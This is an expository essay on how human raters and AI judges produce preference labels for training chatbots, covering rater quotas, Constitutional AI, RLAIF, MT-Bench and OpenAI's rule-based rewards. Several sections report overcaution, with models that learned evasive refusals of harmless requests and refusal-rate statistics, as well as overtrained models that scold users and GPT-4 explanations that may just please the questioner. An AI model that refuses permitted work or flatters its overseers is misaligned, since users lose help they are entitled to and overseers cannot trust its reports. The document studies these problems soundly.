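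If the 2011 quota was real, search raters had two minutes per result. That would have been more than enough time to judge what a page was about, but far too little to research a website's reputation and test its shopping cart, which Google's current guideline requires for some Page Quality ratings.

### An average is easier to meet than a limit

In OpenAI's summary project, Stiennon and colleagues paid labelers by the hour, so a labeler who spent an extra five minutes on a difficult pair was paid for that time. But the researchers kept only labelers who met a threshold for speed as well as agreement, so slow, careful people may have lost the work altogether.

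A labeler might need one minute for each of two easy pairs and seven minutes for a hard one. That averages three minutes per pair, which would meet a three-minute threshold for average speed. A three-minute limit on every pair would not affect the easy pairs, but it would cut four minutes from the hard one, where the guideline is most difficult to apply.

Some workers in the union survey described contractors' "average estimated times" as limits on each task. If a contractor also recalculated the average from recorded times, the limit would automatically get shorter. In this example, the recorded times would become one, one and three minutes, and the average would fall to 1 minute 40 seconds. The survey doesn't establish how contractors set these times.

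Pay per task also gives labelers an incentive to rush. Someone who earns a fixed sum per comparison can double their hourly income by spending half as long on each one, unless quality checks catch the rushed work. Outlier pays its contractors per task, according to *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026).

### Rating answers outside one's expertise

More time helps only if the rater knows enough about the subject to use it. A person without medical training may look up a dose and still not know whether it suits a patient with kidney disease.

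Google once instructed Gemini raters to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to rate it. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported on internal guidance that reversed this rule. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, GlobalLogic's raters were no longer supposed to skip prompts that required specialized knowledge. They were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note about their lack of expertise. They could still skip prompts if much of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form.

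The old rule had weaknesses too. Raters had to recognize the limits of their own knowledge, and the examples of coding and math left it unclear whether a question about a common medicine counted. But the rule was meant to send questions to people who could answer them, and one contractor objected to the change for that reason.

Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings in aggregate help measure how well its systems work but don't directly affect its algorithms. A spokesperson added that the new wording shouldn't necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, because raters would assess only the parts they understood. This defense is reasonable if Google records each quality separately, since someone who knows no chemistry can still tell that a table is badly formatted.

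The defense is weaker if the rater's partial judgment becomes one overall score or preference. Suppose 30% of raters know a subject and choose the correct answer 90% of the time. The other 70% judge by presentation, and because the wrong answer looks better, they choose the correct one only 40% of the time. Overall, the raters choose the correct answer 55% of the time (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4). A reward model fitted to the experts' votes alone would score the correct answer about 2.2 higher than the wrong one. Fitted to everyone's votes, it would score the correct answer only 0.2 higher. Hiring more raters in the same proportions wouldn't restore the larger gap.

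The notes could solve this problem if Google gave less weight to labels from raters who reported a lack of expertise. It is unclear from Engadget's descriptions of the guidance and Google's reply whether Google did this.

Inadequate training has a similar effect. In the union survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 46% of respondents said they were assigned tasks for which they lacked adequate training at least several times a week, and another 37% chose "sometimes", meaning at least once a month. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that 87% were "regularly" assigned such tasks, but this overstates the problem because the figure seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never". One GlobalLogic worker said that raters had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that didn't cover the range of answers they saw.

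Labelers' expertise doesn't help if reviewers and managers ignore it. A former Outlier worker with a background in business said in the survey that a reviewer without that background had marked down one of their responses. Managers advised workers to raise their average by completing more tasks instead of appealing. If such corrections become the reference labels, specialists learn to repeat the mistakes of reviewers who know less about the subject.

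### From a rushed label to a model's mistake

No public study appears to connect a production deadline with a measured error in a deployed model. Stackhouse, who did the work, warned Congress in a letter, and the union survey recorded how accurate workers thought they were. Neither compared rushed labels with correct ones. Wen and colleagues measured errors in their experiment, but their judges weren't working under a contractor's quota.

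A company could investigate this with records it may already have of each rating's time limit, the time the rater took, an independent check of the answer, and the labels used in training. But slow ratings might contain more errors simply because raters spend longer on hard questions. A better test would be to have raters judge the same pairs of answers under randomly assigned limits of three or ten minutes, train one reward model on each set of labels, and compare how often each model scores a false answer above a true one.

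Such a test might find little harm in some settings, because developers can remove bad labels, collect several for each item or check facts in other ways. Google says ratings are far from its only way of promoting accuracy. Without the results, the claim that deadlines made a particular chatbot less truthful is plausible but unproven.

### When the labeler asks a chatbot

A labeler under pressure can also give the task to a language model. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdwork platform, to summarize medical research abstracts. They recorded keystrokes to detect pasted text and trained a classifier to recognize machine-written summaries. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The estimate is based on fewer than 50 summaries, and summarizing is especially easy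 to delegate to a chatbot.

A larger follow-up by Veselovsky and colleagues, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated language model use at about 30% when workers had no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use a model and making one harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. Summaries that workers wrote with a model were good but resembled one another. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero asked participants on a research platform whether they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions, and 34% said they had.

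All three studies concern writing, so they can't be used to determine how many preference labels came from chatbots. They apply most directly to the example answers and written explanations that developers also buy from labelers. For example, Accenture's workers on the Bard project told Bloomberg that their job was to submit as many creative responses as possible each day. There is no evidence that they used chatbots, but that target gave them an incentive to do so.

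Preference labels are harder to investigate, because a click on answer A looks the same whether a person or a model chose it. A worker using a model might paste in the guideline and both answers, or only the answers with a request to pick the better one. In the second case, the model never receives the guideline, so the developer pays for a person's reading of it but gets a label based on the model's general idea of a good answer.

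Undetected chatbot use would also distort later comparisons between labelers and AI judges. Suppose an AI judge agrees with 65% of the labels that people produced themselves and 95% of those they took from a model similar to the judge. If 30% of the supposedly human labels came from that model, the measured agreement rate would be 74% (0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.95), which overstates the judge's agreement with people by nine percentage points.

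## How were AI judges given the labelers' job?

While some crowdworkers secretly used chatbots to do their tasks, developers began openly using language models as labelers. Anthropic did this in 2022 for judgments of harm, and researchers at Google and Microsoft published their own tests in 2023. All three teams turned a guideline into a prompt and compared the model's choices with human ones. But they used different people for the comparison, so their agreement rates measure different things.

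### From guideline to label

An AI judge's prompt contains much of what a labeler would see on screen: instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the user's question, and two candidate outputs marked A and B. The prompt stops where the answer should begin. The developer can let the model write out its choice, but often uses the model's probabilities instead. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. If it gives "A" a probability of 0.30 and "B" 0.10, with the rest spread over other tokens, the developer divides each number by their sum to get 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. These become the preference label.

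Researchers call the probability an AI judge gives each answer a soft label, because it records a proportion instead of a single winner. In the reward model's loss, one judge that gives answer A a probability of 0.73 has the same effect as 100 labelers who split 73 to 27 in favor of A. But the soft label describes one model's probabilities, not how many people prefer each answer, so it may not be near one half even when the public is divided.

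A developer can also do without the reward model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) tested a direct method at Google in which the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 while the chat model trains. The score is the average of the ten numbers, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge splits its probability evenly between 7 and 8, the answer scores 7.5. The method then rescales the score to lie between −1 and 1. Using the judge's scores directly avoids a weakness of reward models, which learn from an early chat model's outputs and become less reliable as training changes those outputs.

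### Sixteen principles in place of harmlessness labels

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced Anthropic's human labels for harmlessness with AI labels but kept the human labels for helpfulness. In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts meant to provoke harmful behavior. It then criticized its answers using a written principle and rewrote them, and Anthropic trained a new model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, this new model gave two answers to each of 182,831 prompts, and an AI judge chose the less harmful one. Anthropic mixed these labels with 135,296 human labels for helpfulness and trained one reward model on both.

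The judge's guideline consisted of 16 short principles, which the researchers say they chose in a fairly ad hoc way. For each comparison, the judge received one of them, drawn at random. One principle was to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say, and another was to choose the more age-appropriate and family-friendly response.

Suppose a teenager asks about contraception and the two answers are a frank medical explanation and a vague one. The frank answer might fit the first principle better and the vague one the second, so the label could depend on which principle was drawn. The researchers wanted this variety, though in a human labeler it would look like inconsistent reading. They found that a mixture of principles made the reward model more robust than a single principle did. Every principle was equally likely to be drawn, so none had priority,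 much as DeepMind gave each of Sparrow's rules the same weight.

Anthropic also tried a judge that reasoned step by step before choosing. Its reasoning usually named a winner, which pushed the probability it gave each answer close to 0% or 100%, and chat models trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Anthropic therefore limited every probability to between 40% and 60%. With this limit, the score gap that best fits a label is at most ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, which is the gap a 60–40 vote would imply, even when one answer is blatantly harmful.

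The researchers checked the judge's choices against 438 pairs of responses in which they had picked the better one themselves. Their picks reflect their intent more closely than crowdworkers' labels would. On an older, easier set of 221 pairs, models could exceed 90% accuracy. On the full set, which added 217 harder pairs, the largest judges came close to the accuracy of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, but did not quite match it. The researchers had written the pairs to have a right answer, so the test provides little evidence about borderline cases.

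Crowdworkers then compared the finished chat models. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the model trained on AI harmlessness labels less harmful than the one trained on human labels. But the guideline had also changed. When Anthropic collected the human labels, it had asked workers to consider only harm. Refusing to answer does no harm, so workers rewarded evasive responses and the model learned to give them. For the new comparison, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The new instructions therefore penalized the evasiveness that the model had learned from the older labels, while Bai and colleagues had designed constitutional AI to avoid evasion. A fairer test of people against an AI judge would have used new human labels collected under the new instructions.

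The project does show how quickly a developer can revise an AI judge's guideline. Some overtrained models scolded users or added stock reassurance such as "you are valued". The researchers rewrote several principles to discourage preachy and overreactive responses, which seemed to help. With human labelers, the same correction would have required another round of paid labeling.

### What a detailed guideline added

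Google's researchers compared a short prompt with a detailed one when using PaLM 2, a Google language model of the time, to judge summaries of Reddit posts from OpenAI's 2020 project and responses from Anthropic's 2022 assistant project. In the short prompt for summaries, they told the model it was an expert rater and asked which of two summaries was better. The detailed prompt added more than 300 words resembling the instructions human labelers receive, including definitions of coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. For example, an accurate summary doesn't mix people up or include things that aren't in the post.

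The guideline OpenAI's labelers used for comparisons listed six qualities in rough order of importance. Google's detailed text doesn't rank its qualities, so the judge has to decide how to weigh accuracy against coverage. Under "overall quality", the judge can also consider anything else that seems important.

The table shows how often the judge agreed with the human labels. Chance agreement is 50%.

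| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Short, with reasoning first | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed, with reasoning first | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

For summaries, the detailed text raised agreement by 1.3 percentage points, a net gain of 40 to 50 labels in a sample of 3,000 to 4,000. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first, without any definitions, worked just as well. For helpfulness, the detailed text made almost no difference. Lee and colleagues suggest that definitions help more with summaries because summaries are harder to judge. The judge may also have already applied similar standards to summaries without the definitions, or it may have made little use of them. We can't tell which explanation is right from the net gain alone, and many more labels could have changed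 in opposite directions and cancelled out.

Adding two worked examples to the short prompt raised agreement on harmlessness from 69.4% to 72.1%, but adding eight to the detailed prompt lowered agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%.

Google's researchers compare their judge's best result for summaries, 78%, with the 73% to 77% agreement among people in OpenAI's project. The comparison favors the judge, because Google tested it only on summaries about which the human labeler had been highly confident, while the human rates include less clear-cut cases.

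Even so, the AI labels were good enough to train chat models similar to those trained on human labels. People preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels to those from the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human labels. When people compared the two trained models' summaries directly, they preferred each model's equally often. Google estimated that an AI label cost about 6 cents at 2023 prices and a human label 67 cents.

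The direct method kept almost none of the written guideline. The prompt for summaries defined a score of 1 as "awful" and 10 as "perfect", and left the judge to decide what makes a summary perfect. People still preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a model that used the same small judge through a reward model.

### GPT-4 as a search rater

In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the job of a search rater at Microsoft. They began with 3,000 query-document pairs from TREC, a series of research exercises in document search. Their prompt closely followed the instructions for TREC's human assessors. A document counted as relevant if someone writing a report on the topic would use any of its information. The reference labels came from the assessors who had written the topics, and so knew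 best what each query meant.

The researchers tested 32 prompts made by including or leaving out five optional parts. Agreement with the assessors ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.64, depending on the prompt.

| Optional part of the prompt | Average change in kappa |
|---|---|
| Score topicality and trustworthiness before giving an overall score | +0.21 |
| Explain which documents should count as relevant | +0.06 |
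| Describe the query in other words | +0.01 |
| Tell the model that it is a search quality rater | −0.04 |
| Ask it to simulate five raters | −0.13 |

Thomas and colleagues used the phrase "search quality rater" to invoke Google's published guideline without including its text, assuming the model already knew it. The phrase made agreement slightly worse. The largest gain came from asking for separate scores for topicality and trustworthiness, although the prompt defined neither term. They suspect that working in steps helped more than the particular qualities scored. If so, the judge benefited from a better-organized task rather than a more precise guideline.

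Microsoft's researchers also wrote 42 paraphrases of the best prompt. Kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72 across them, and the researchers couldn't tell from the wording which versions would do well. A reader who understands a guideline should give the same labels when it is reworded without a change of meaning. The researchers dealt with this by trying many wordings and keeping the one that best matched trusted labels. When they chose the best paraphrase on a random half of the documents, it beat the original prompt on the other half in 989 of 1,000 trials. The method still requires human labels that the developer trusts.

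For comparison, the researchers cite kappas of 0.24 to 0.52 for crowdworkers who rejudged TREC documents, 0.58 for people in a controlled laboratory, and 0.52 between two groups of trained assessors. These studies used different samples, so they support only the rough conclusion that a well-prompted GPT-4 agreed with assessors about as well as other people did.

Microsoft had a better reference for its own search engine, Bing. Real searchers had marked results as good, neutral or bad at about the time they searched, which gave the company about 2.5 million pairs of better and worse results. It could then compare the judgments of several kinds of labeler with those of the people who had needed the information.

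| Labeler | Accuracy relative to typical crowdworkers | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typical crowdworkers | – | 1 |
| Best crowdworkers, with training and close oversight | +19% | 5 |
| Employees, mainly scientists and engineers | +24% | 8 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 |

Microsoft reports accuracy only relative to typical crowdworkers. If they were right 60% of the time, for example, employees would be right about 74% of the time and GPT-4 about 77%. Microsoft had also chosen GPT-4's prompt based on how well the resulting labels agreed with searchers, much as OpenAI chose labelers based on how well they agreed with its researchers.

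This is the strongest of the three results, because the reference doesn't depend on other hired labelers. But it concerns what Coyne calls evidence. GPT-4 was better than Microsoft's employees at predicting what searchers wanted, and a judge could do this by departing from a guideline that was wrong about searchers. The researchers wanted to satisfy searchers, so they had no reason to object to such a departure.

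### Agreement on chatbot answers

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues reported in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) that GPT-4 agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 labelers, mostly graduate students, on six models' answers to 80 two-part questions. For the first part of each question, the agreement rates were as follows:

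| Votes counted | Chance | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ties | 50% | 85% (kappa 0.70) | 81% (kappa 0.62) |
| With ties | 33% | 66% (kappa 0.49) | 63% (kappa 0.45) |

The better-known figures of 85% and 81% leave out the roughly one-third of comparisons in which at least one judge called a tie or GPT-4 changed its choice when the answers swapped places. Agreement also depended on which models wrote the answers, ranging from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

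GPT-4 could have agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other without reading the questions more carefully. Two people who each occasionally make an unusual choice will agree with each other less often than either does with a judge that always sides with the majority. Suppose people split in the same proportion on every question. For two of them to agree 81% of the time, about 89% must choose the majority's answer (0.89² + 0.11² is roughly 0.81). A judge that always chose that answer would agree with a random person 89% of the time, which is higher than GPT-4's 85%.

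When labelers disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. The labelers found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some may have noticed a real mistake, and others may have given in to a confident argument. It's impossible to tell which from the final vote, as it was when the OpenAI researchers discussed their disagreements.

Zheng and colleagues found similar agreement, 87% with ties excluded, on Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can compare two anonymous chatbots. Visitors vote according to their own preferences, so a judge can predict their votes without being able to apply a company's rules.

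### Why matching human labels is a weak test

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) follows a common practice in treating Chatbot Arena votes as ground truth when it measures the quality of AI judges. This makes sense if the aim is to predict votes, but if the aim is to apply a guideline, the ground truth includes the labelers' own mistakes in interpreting it. Suppose labelers follow a guideline on 80% of pairs and wrongly choose the longer answer on the other 20%. Three hypothetical judges would then score as follows.

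| Judge | Agreement with labelers | Agreement with the guideline's authors |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the guideline perfectly | 80% | 100% |
| Copies the labelers, including their preference for length | 100% | 80% |
| Makes its own random mistakes on 20% of pairs | 68% | 80% |

A developer who picks the judge with the highest agreement rate will pick the one that copies the labelers' mistakes.

OpenAI's researchers agreed with their labelers on about 77% of comparisons, so a judge that always chose as the researchers did would have matched the labelers about 77% of the time on similar pairs. Google's judge agreed with labelers on 78% of somewhat easier pairs. The other 22% could be the judge's mistakes, the labelers' mistakes, or cases that the guideline doesn't settle. A perfect match with Anthropic's older harmlessness labels would have been undesirable, because the judge would have learned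 to reward evasion.

One of Google's experiments suggests that closer agreement with labelers doesn't always produce a better model. The researchers trained one summary model on labels from the short prompt and another on labels from the detailed prompt with reasoning. People preferred the second model's summaries 59% of the time, or about 55% after correcting for length. Yet its reward model agreed with human labels only 74.2% of the time, compared with 77.9% for the first model's. The experiment compared only one pair of models, and the prompts differed in both detail and reasoning, so it can't show that the detailed guideline caused the improvement.

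A judge can also reach a defensible label by misreading the text. In one of Google's examples, a man worries because his girlfriend hasn't started college. The judge rejected a summary that awkwardly mentions her "lack of college graduation", partly because the judge took it to say that she had graduated. The other summary was clearer, so a careful labeler might have chosen it too, and you couldn't detect the error from the label alone.

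Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, argue that human labels are too inconsistent to serve as a gold standard. They cite the 63% agreement between people in the study by Zheng and colleagues, although that figure includes ties and is well above the 33% expected by chance. Their test, which uses no human labels, checks whether a judge keeps its choice when two answers swap places and whether its choices form a coherent ranking. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models at the time, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. People were also inconsistent, on about a third of pairs in complex tasks.

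Consistency is a useful requirement, but a judge could meet it by always picking the longest answer, without understanding the guideline. A more direct test would compare the judge's labels with labels from the people who wrote the guideline, on cases where a habit such as favoring long answers would lead to the wrong choice. Anthropic included some pairs like this, in which a helpful and harmless response should beat an evasive one. A developer could also reverse a rule and check whether the judge's labels change in the right cases. For instance, the developer could put helpfulness above truthfulness, as OpenAI did when it collected InstructGPT's training labels.

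### Rubrics and trained judges

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers first used AI feedback for preference labels, then to evaluate finished models, and later to provide rewards based on rubrics. A rubric lists the criteria for a good answer, and the AI judge's score against those criteria becomes the reward. This extends reinforcement learning to tasks where a program can't check the result. When a program can check the result, as with many math problems, a developer may need neither a labeler nor an AI judge.

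A rubric could have settled the dispute between Ana and Ben over the tenant's email. Suppose it awards two points for including the amount of the deposit, one for the date, and four for making no false legal claims. Output A includes the amount and date but gives a wrong deadline, so it gets three points. Output B leaves the amount and date blank but makes no false claims, so it gets four and wins. If avoiding false legal claims were worth only two points, A would win three to two. The rubric's author has made the trade-off that the InstructGPT guideline left to labelers, but the judge still has to find out whether the legal claim is false.

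A judge can also write its own rubric. Feng and colleagues found that this reduced inconsistency on individual pairs by about 16%. They attribute much of the inconsistency to judges applying different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question, and a rubric keeps the standard fixed. But if the rubric includes a criterion the developer didn't intend, the judge will apply that criterion more consistently too.

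A developer could put a guideline longer than Anthropic's principles into the prompt, even a company's entire published specification of its model's behavior. Google's results for summaries are a reason to test whether the extra text changes the labels, instead of assuming that the judge will use it.

Other developers train models to judge. *FairJudge* (2026) lists several, including JudgeLM and PandaLM, as well as judges that work from explicit rubrics, such as Prometheus. Developers can train a judge on people's past choices. Zheng and colleagues, for example, trained an open model, Vicuna-13B, on Chatbot Arena votes and reported promising early results. In this way, labelers may help train a system that takes over some of their work. The judge can learn the labelers' habits along with their standards, and may keep those habits when it receives a new guideline.

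### What people still do

People kept important parts of the work in all three handovers.

| Project | Work of the AI judge | Work that people kept |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, constitutional AI | Harmlessness labels | Writing the principles, helpfulness labels, comparing the finished models |
| Google, summaries and chat | Preference labels or direct scores | Writing the prompts, labels for testing them, rating the finished models |
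| Microsoft, Bing | Relevance labels for most internal measurements | Searchers' feedback for choosing the prompt, expert labels |

Rating also remained a large occupation in 2025, as GlobalLogic's workforce shows.

Some researchers now combine human and AI labels. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes work on using a small set of high-quality human labels to correct a large set of biased AI labels, with mathematical guarantees that the method can recover human preferences. Simply pooling the labels may not help. When Google trained a reward model on both kinds, people preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 74% when the reward model was trained on human labels alone. This difference could be due to chance.

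Lee and colleagues recommend that trained human experts remain the gold standard in high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and employment. Good human labels take time. The graduate-level researchers in the study by Feng and colleagues averaged 7.3 minutes on an easy comparison and 10.4 minutes on a hard one, while some of Bard's raters had three minutes. AI judges could free some of the money needed for careful human labeling. At Google's 2023 prices, the budget for 1,000 ordinary human labels could instead buy about 5,600 AI labels and 50 human labels at ten times the usual price.

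## Which labeling failures did AI judges remove?

When some of OpenAI's labelers ranked possible answers to users who had written about harming themselves, they favored answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped anyone in another country. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) use this case in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* to illustrate what can happen when instructions are underspecified. It is an example of gap-filling, because the labelers in effect assumed that the user lived in the United States.

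In response, the researchers wrote much more specific rules and had a language model apply them. They then trained one chat model on human safety labels and another on the AI judge's scores, both under the same policy, and compared the models.

### Turning a policy into yes/no questions

The policy covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. It called for a brief refusal of some requests (a "hard refusal"), a sympathetic one for users at risk of self-harm (a "soft refusal"), and full compliance with everything else, including harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as classifying a hateful text.

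OpenAI broke this policy into 21 propositions, which are simple statements about an answer, such as "it contains a short apology", "it uses judgmental language" or "it provides resources". OpenAI also specified which propositions should be true for each type of response. An ideal hard refusal contains only an apology and a statement that the model can't comply.

The AI judge, which OpenAI calls a grader, checked one proposition at a time and could output only "yes" or "no". Its probability of "yes" gave a number φ between 0 and 1. OpenAI multiplied each number by a weight w and added the results to the score from an ordinary reward model, which had learned only from labels for helpfulness:

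total reward = reward model score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ.

OpenAI used the propositions to calculate some of the φ values, each of which was the probability that the answer belonged to a particular overall class. The five classes ranged from "ideal" to "disallowed".

To set the weights, OpenAI generated four answers of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts and ranked them by the policy. It then chose the weights that minimized, on average over pairs of answers,

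loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer).

The loss on a pair is zero when the better answer scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to an answer that contains forbidden instructions and 1.5 to a polite refusal. For the loss to be zero, the weighted propositions must add at least 1.5 more to the refusal than to the other answer.

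This method removes one source of misweighting. Ana and Ben each had to decide how much a false legal claim mattered in the tenant's email, whereas OpenAI's formula applies the same weights to every answer of a given type.

The hotline problem also disappears, but mostly because of a written rule that human labelers could have followed too. For soft refusals, the researchers decided that an answer should preferably not provide resources, so an answer with a US number ranks below an otherwise identical one without it. The rule counts against a US hotline number even when the user lives in the United States. Another rule counts against answers that request information, which discourages the model from asking which country the user is in.

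### How accurate was the grader?

OpenAI's researchers labeled 518 answers themselves and adjusted the grader's prompts by hand until its judgments matched theirs well. On this set, the smallest grader was right 44% of the time on average, the next two sizes 68% and 75%, and the largest, about the size of GPT-4, 94%. Accuracy on new answers may be lower, because the researchers tuned the prompts on the same set.

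The averages can also mislead when a property is rare. On threatening language, the smallest grader was right 3% of the time and the next size up 98%. We would expect this if hardly any answers contained threats and the smallest grader nearly always output "yes" while the next nearly always output "no". A grader can therefore score very well on such a proposition without recognizing a threat. The largest grader's lowest score was 83%, on whether an answer fully complied with the request. This question is harder because full compliance requires the answer to be complete and accurate.

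### Human labels against rule-based rewards

The labelers in the comparison knew the policy and had labeled similar prompts for several months. For each prompt, they sampled four answers from a model and rated them from 1 to 7, using detailed scoring guidelines.

Members of the research team then judged the finished chat models without seeing which model had written each answer. They classed 283 of the test requests as harmless and 70 as requiring a hard refusal.

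| Training data for safety | Answers without forbidden content | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness labels only) | 93.6% | 1.9% |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 15.3% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 3.0% |

Mu and colleagues combine safety and willingness to help in a single F1 score. Rule-based rewards scored 97.1 and human labels scored 91.7. But the model with no safety training scored 95.8, so unsafe answers lower the score very little.

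The 97.3% also overstates how well the model handled harmful requests. The reported margin of error implies a sample of roughly 330 answers, so the figure evidently includes answers to harmless requests, which seldom contain anything forbidden. That leaves about nine unsafe answers. If all nine were replies to the 70 harmful requests, the model failed on about 13% of those.

A separate test used 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier that OpenAI didn't use in training, found unsafe content in 4.8% of answers from the model trained with rule-based rewards and 1.2% from the model trained on human labels. Training with the AI judge produced a model that refused far fewer harmless requests but gave more unsafe answers.

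The gap in refusals also depends on the prompts. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, the human-label model refused 4.5% of them and the other model refused 0.5%.

OpenAI's largest set of results comes from an automatic evaluation that reused the grader and its propositions. If the grader misses a certain kind of bad answer, the chat model can learn to give such answers and the evaluation will miss them too. Mu and colleagues acknowledge this risk of correlated errors. The human evaluation and Llama Guard are therefore better evidence. Both match the automatic results on which model was safer, and the human evaluation also matches them on which model refused fewer harmless requests.

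### Does the AI judge deserve the credit?

The history of the data suggests that the 15% refusal rate came from which answers labelers rated, rather than from labelers misreading the policy and rewarding too much caution. OpenAI's first model trained on the human labels refused every harmless request in the evaluation set, and the researchers traced this to the choice of answers. They had told labelers to collect diverse answers, but not how often to include a refusal of a harmless request. Only a third of the harmless prompts came with one, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The reward model therefore scored refusals of harmless requests nearly the same as helpful answers.

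Every label in that dataset could have been correct. A labeler who gave 7 to a perfect refusal of a criminal request had followed the guideline exactly, but the data had too few counterexamples in which refusing was the wrong response. To fix this, OpenAI added a stock refusal to the poor answers for every harmless prompt, and the 15% comes from the model trained on the revised data. The researchers don't establish why that model still refused so often, so labelers misreading the guideline may or may not have contributed.

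Rule-based rewards avoid the coverage problem because the grader scores the chat model's own answers during training. If the model refuses a harmless request, it gets a lower reward, even if no one had collected an example. In an experiment with a smaller chat model, OpenAI kept the reward model trained on human safety labels and added rule-based rewards to it. Refusals of harmless requests fell by 16 percentage points.

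It is also unclear how much OpenAI gained from replacing people and how much from splitting up the policy. The study compared labelers who gave each answer one overall rating with an AI judge that answered many narrow questions. It didn't test people on the narrow questions or an AI judge on the overall rating. Mu and colleagues observe that language models are more accurate on specific questions than on a whole policy, but people also seem to do better on specific questions. DeepMind's labelers agreed more about Sparrow's specific rules than about harm in general, and detailed rules greatly increased agreement in Röttger and colleagues' study of hate speech.

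The AI judge clearly reduced human labeling. DeepMind collected more than 14,000 labeled conversations to train the models that checked Sparrow's rules, whereas OpenAI needed labels for only 518 answers. When OpenAI cut its human safety data to 518 answers as well, the model trained on that data was somewhat less safe and refused more harmless requests than the one trained with rule-based rewards. OpenAI calls this only a rough comparison, because different people had labeled the two sets.

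### Revising a guideline in hours

Mu and colleagues found that human labels were slow to correct. They audited a sample every week but discovered some problems only after they had trained a chat model. A developer can revise an AI judge's guideline without paying for another round of labeling, as Anthropic did with its principles.

OpenAI tested this advantage with a reward model trained on outdated safety labels, which had made the chat model too cautious. Adding rule-based rewards reduced refusals of harmless requests by about 10 percentage points and made the model safer, without relabeling the old data. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* says the company had used the method since the launch of GPT-4.

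OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) had made a similar case for AI judges that decide whether users' posts break a platform's rules. It claims that GPT-4 shortened the cycle of policy changes from months to hours. Policy experts write a guideline and label a small "golden set" of examples. GPT-4 then reads the guideline and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasons, look for ambiguity in the guideline, revise it and run the test again.

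Suppose a guideline bans "instructions for making weapons", and GPT-4 flags a post about sharpening kitchen knives that the experts had allowed. The experts can add a sentence about household tools to the guideline and see within minutes whether the label changes. A team of moderators might also misread the original guideline, but their misreadings would take longer to collect and would be mixed with errors caused by inattention.

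This procedure improves the guideline as well as the labels, and a clearer guideline would help human moderators too. But if experts revise the guideline until one model matches a few dozen labels, the wording may suit only that model and those examples. They need to test it on new examples to find out. GPT-4's explanations may also mislead them. Techdirt's *OpenAI Says GPT-4 Is Great For Content Moderation* objects that nobody can tell whether such an explanation is accurate or just what the questioner wants to hear.

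Quick revision didn't make GPT-4 as good as experienced, well-trained moderators in OpenAI's own comparison. The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4* describes GPT-4 as on par with lightly trained moderators, while SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that it did better than them. The Decoder adds that well-trained moderators led in every area tested, though often by a small margin. Thorough training evidently taught people something that GPT-4 didn't get from the written policy.

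*Watch Your Language* (2024), an independent test of a weaker model, GPT-3.5, gave less encouraging results. The model applied the written rules of Reddit communities, and the study compared its decisions with those of the human moderators. In the median community, the model matched the moderators on 64% of comments. When it marked a comment for removal, the moderators had removed it 83% of the time. Some of the mismatch may come from moderators' unwritten customs.

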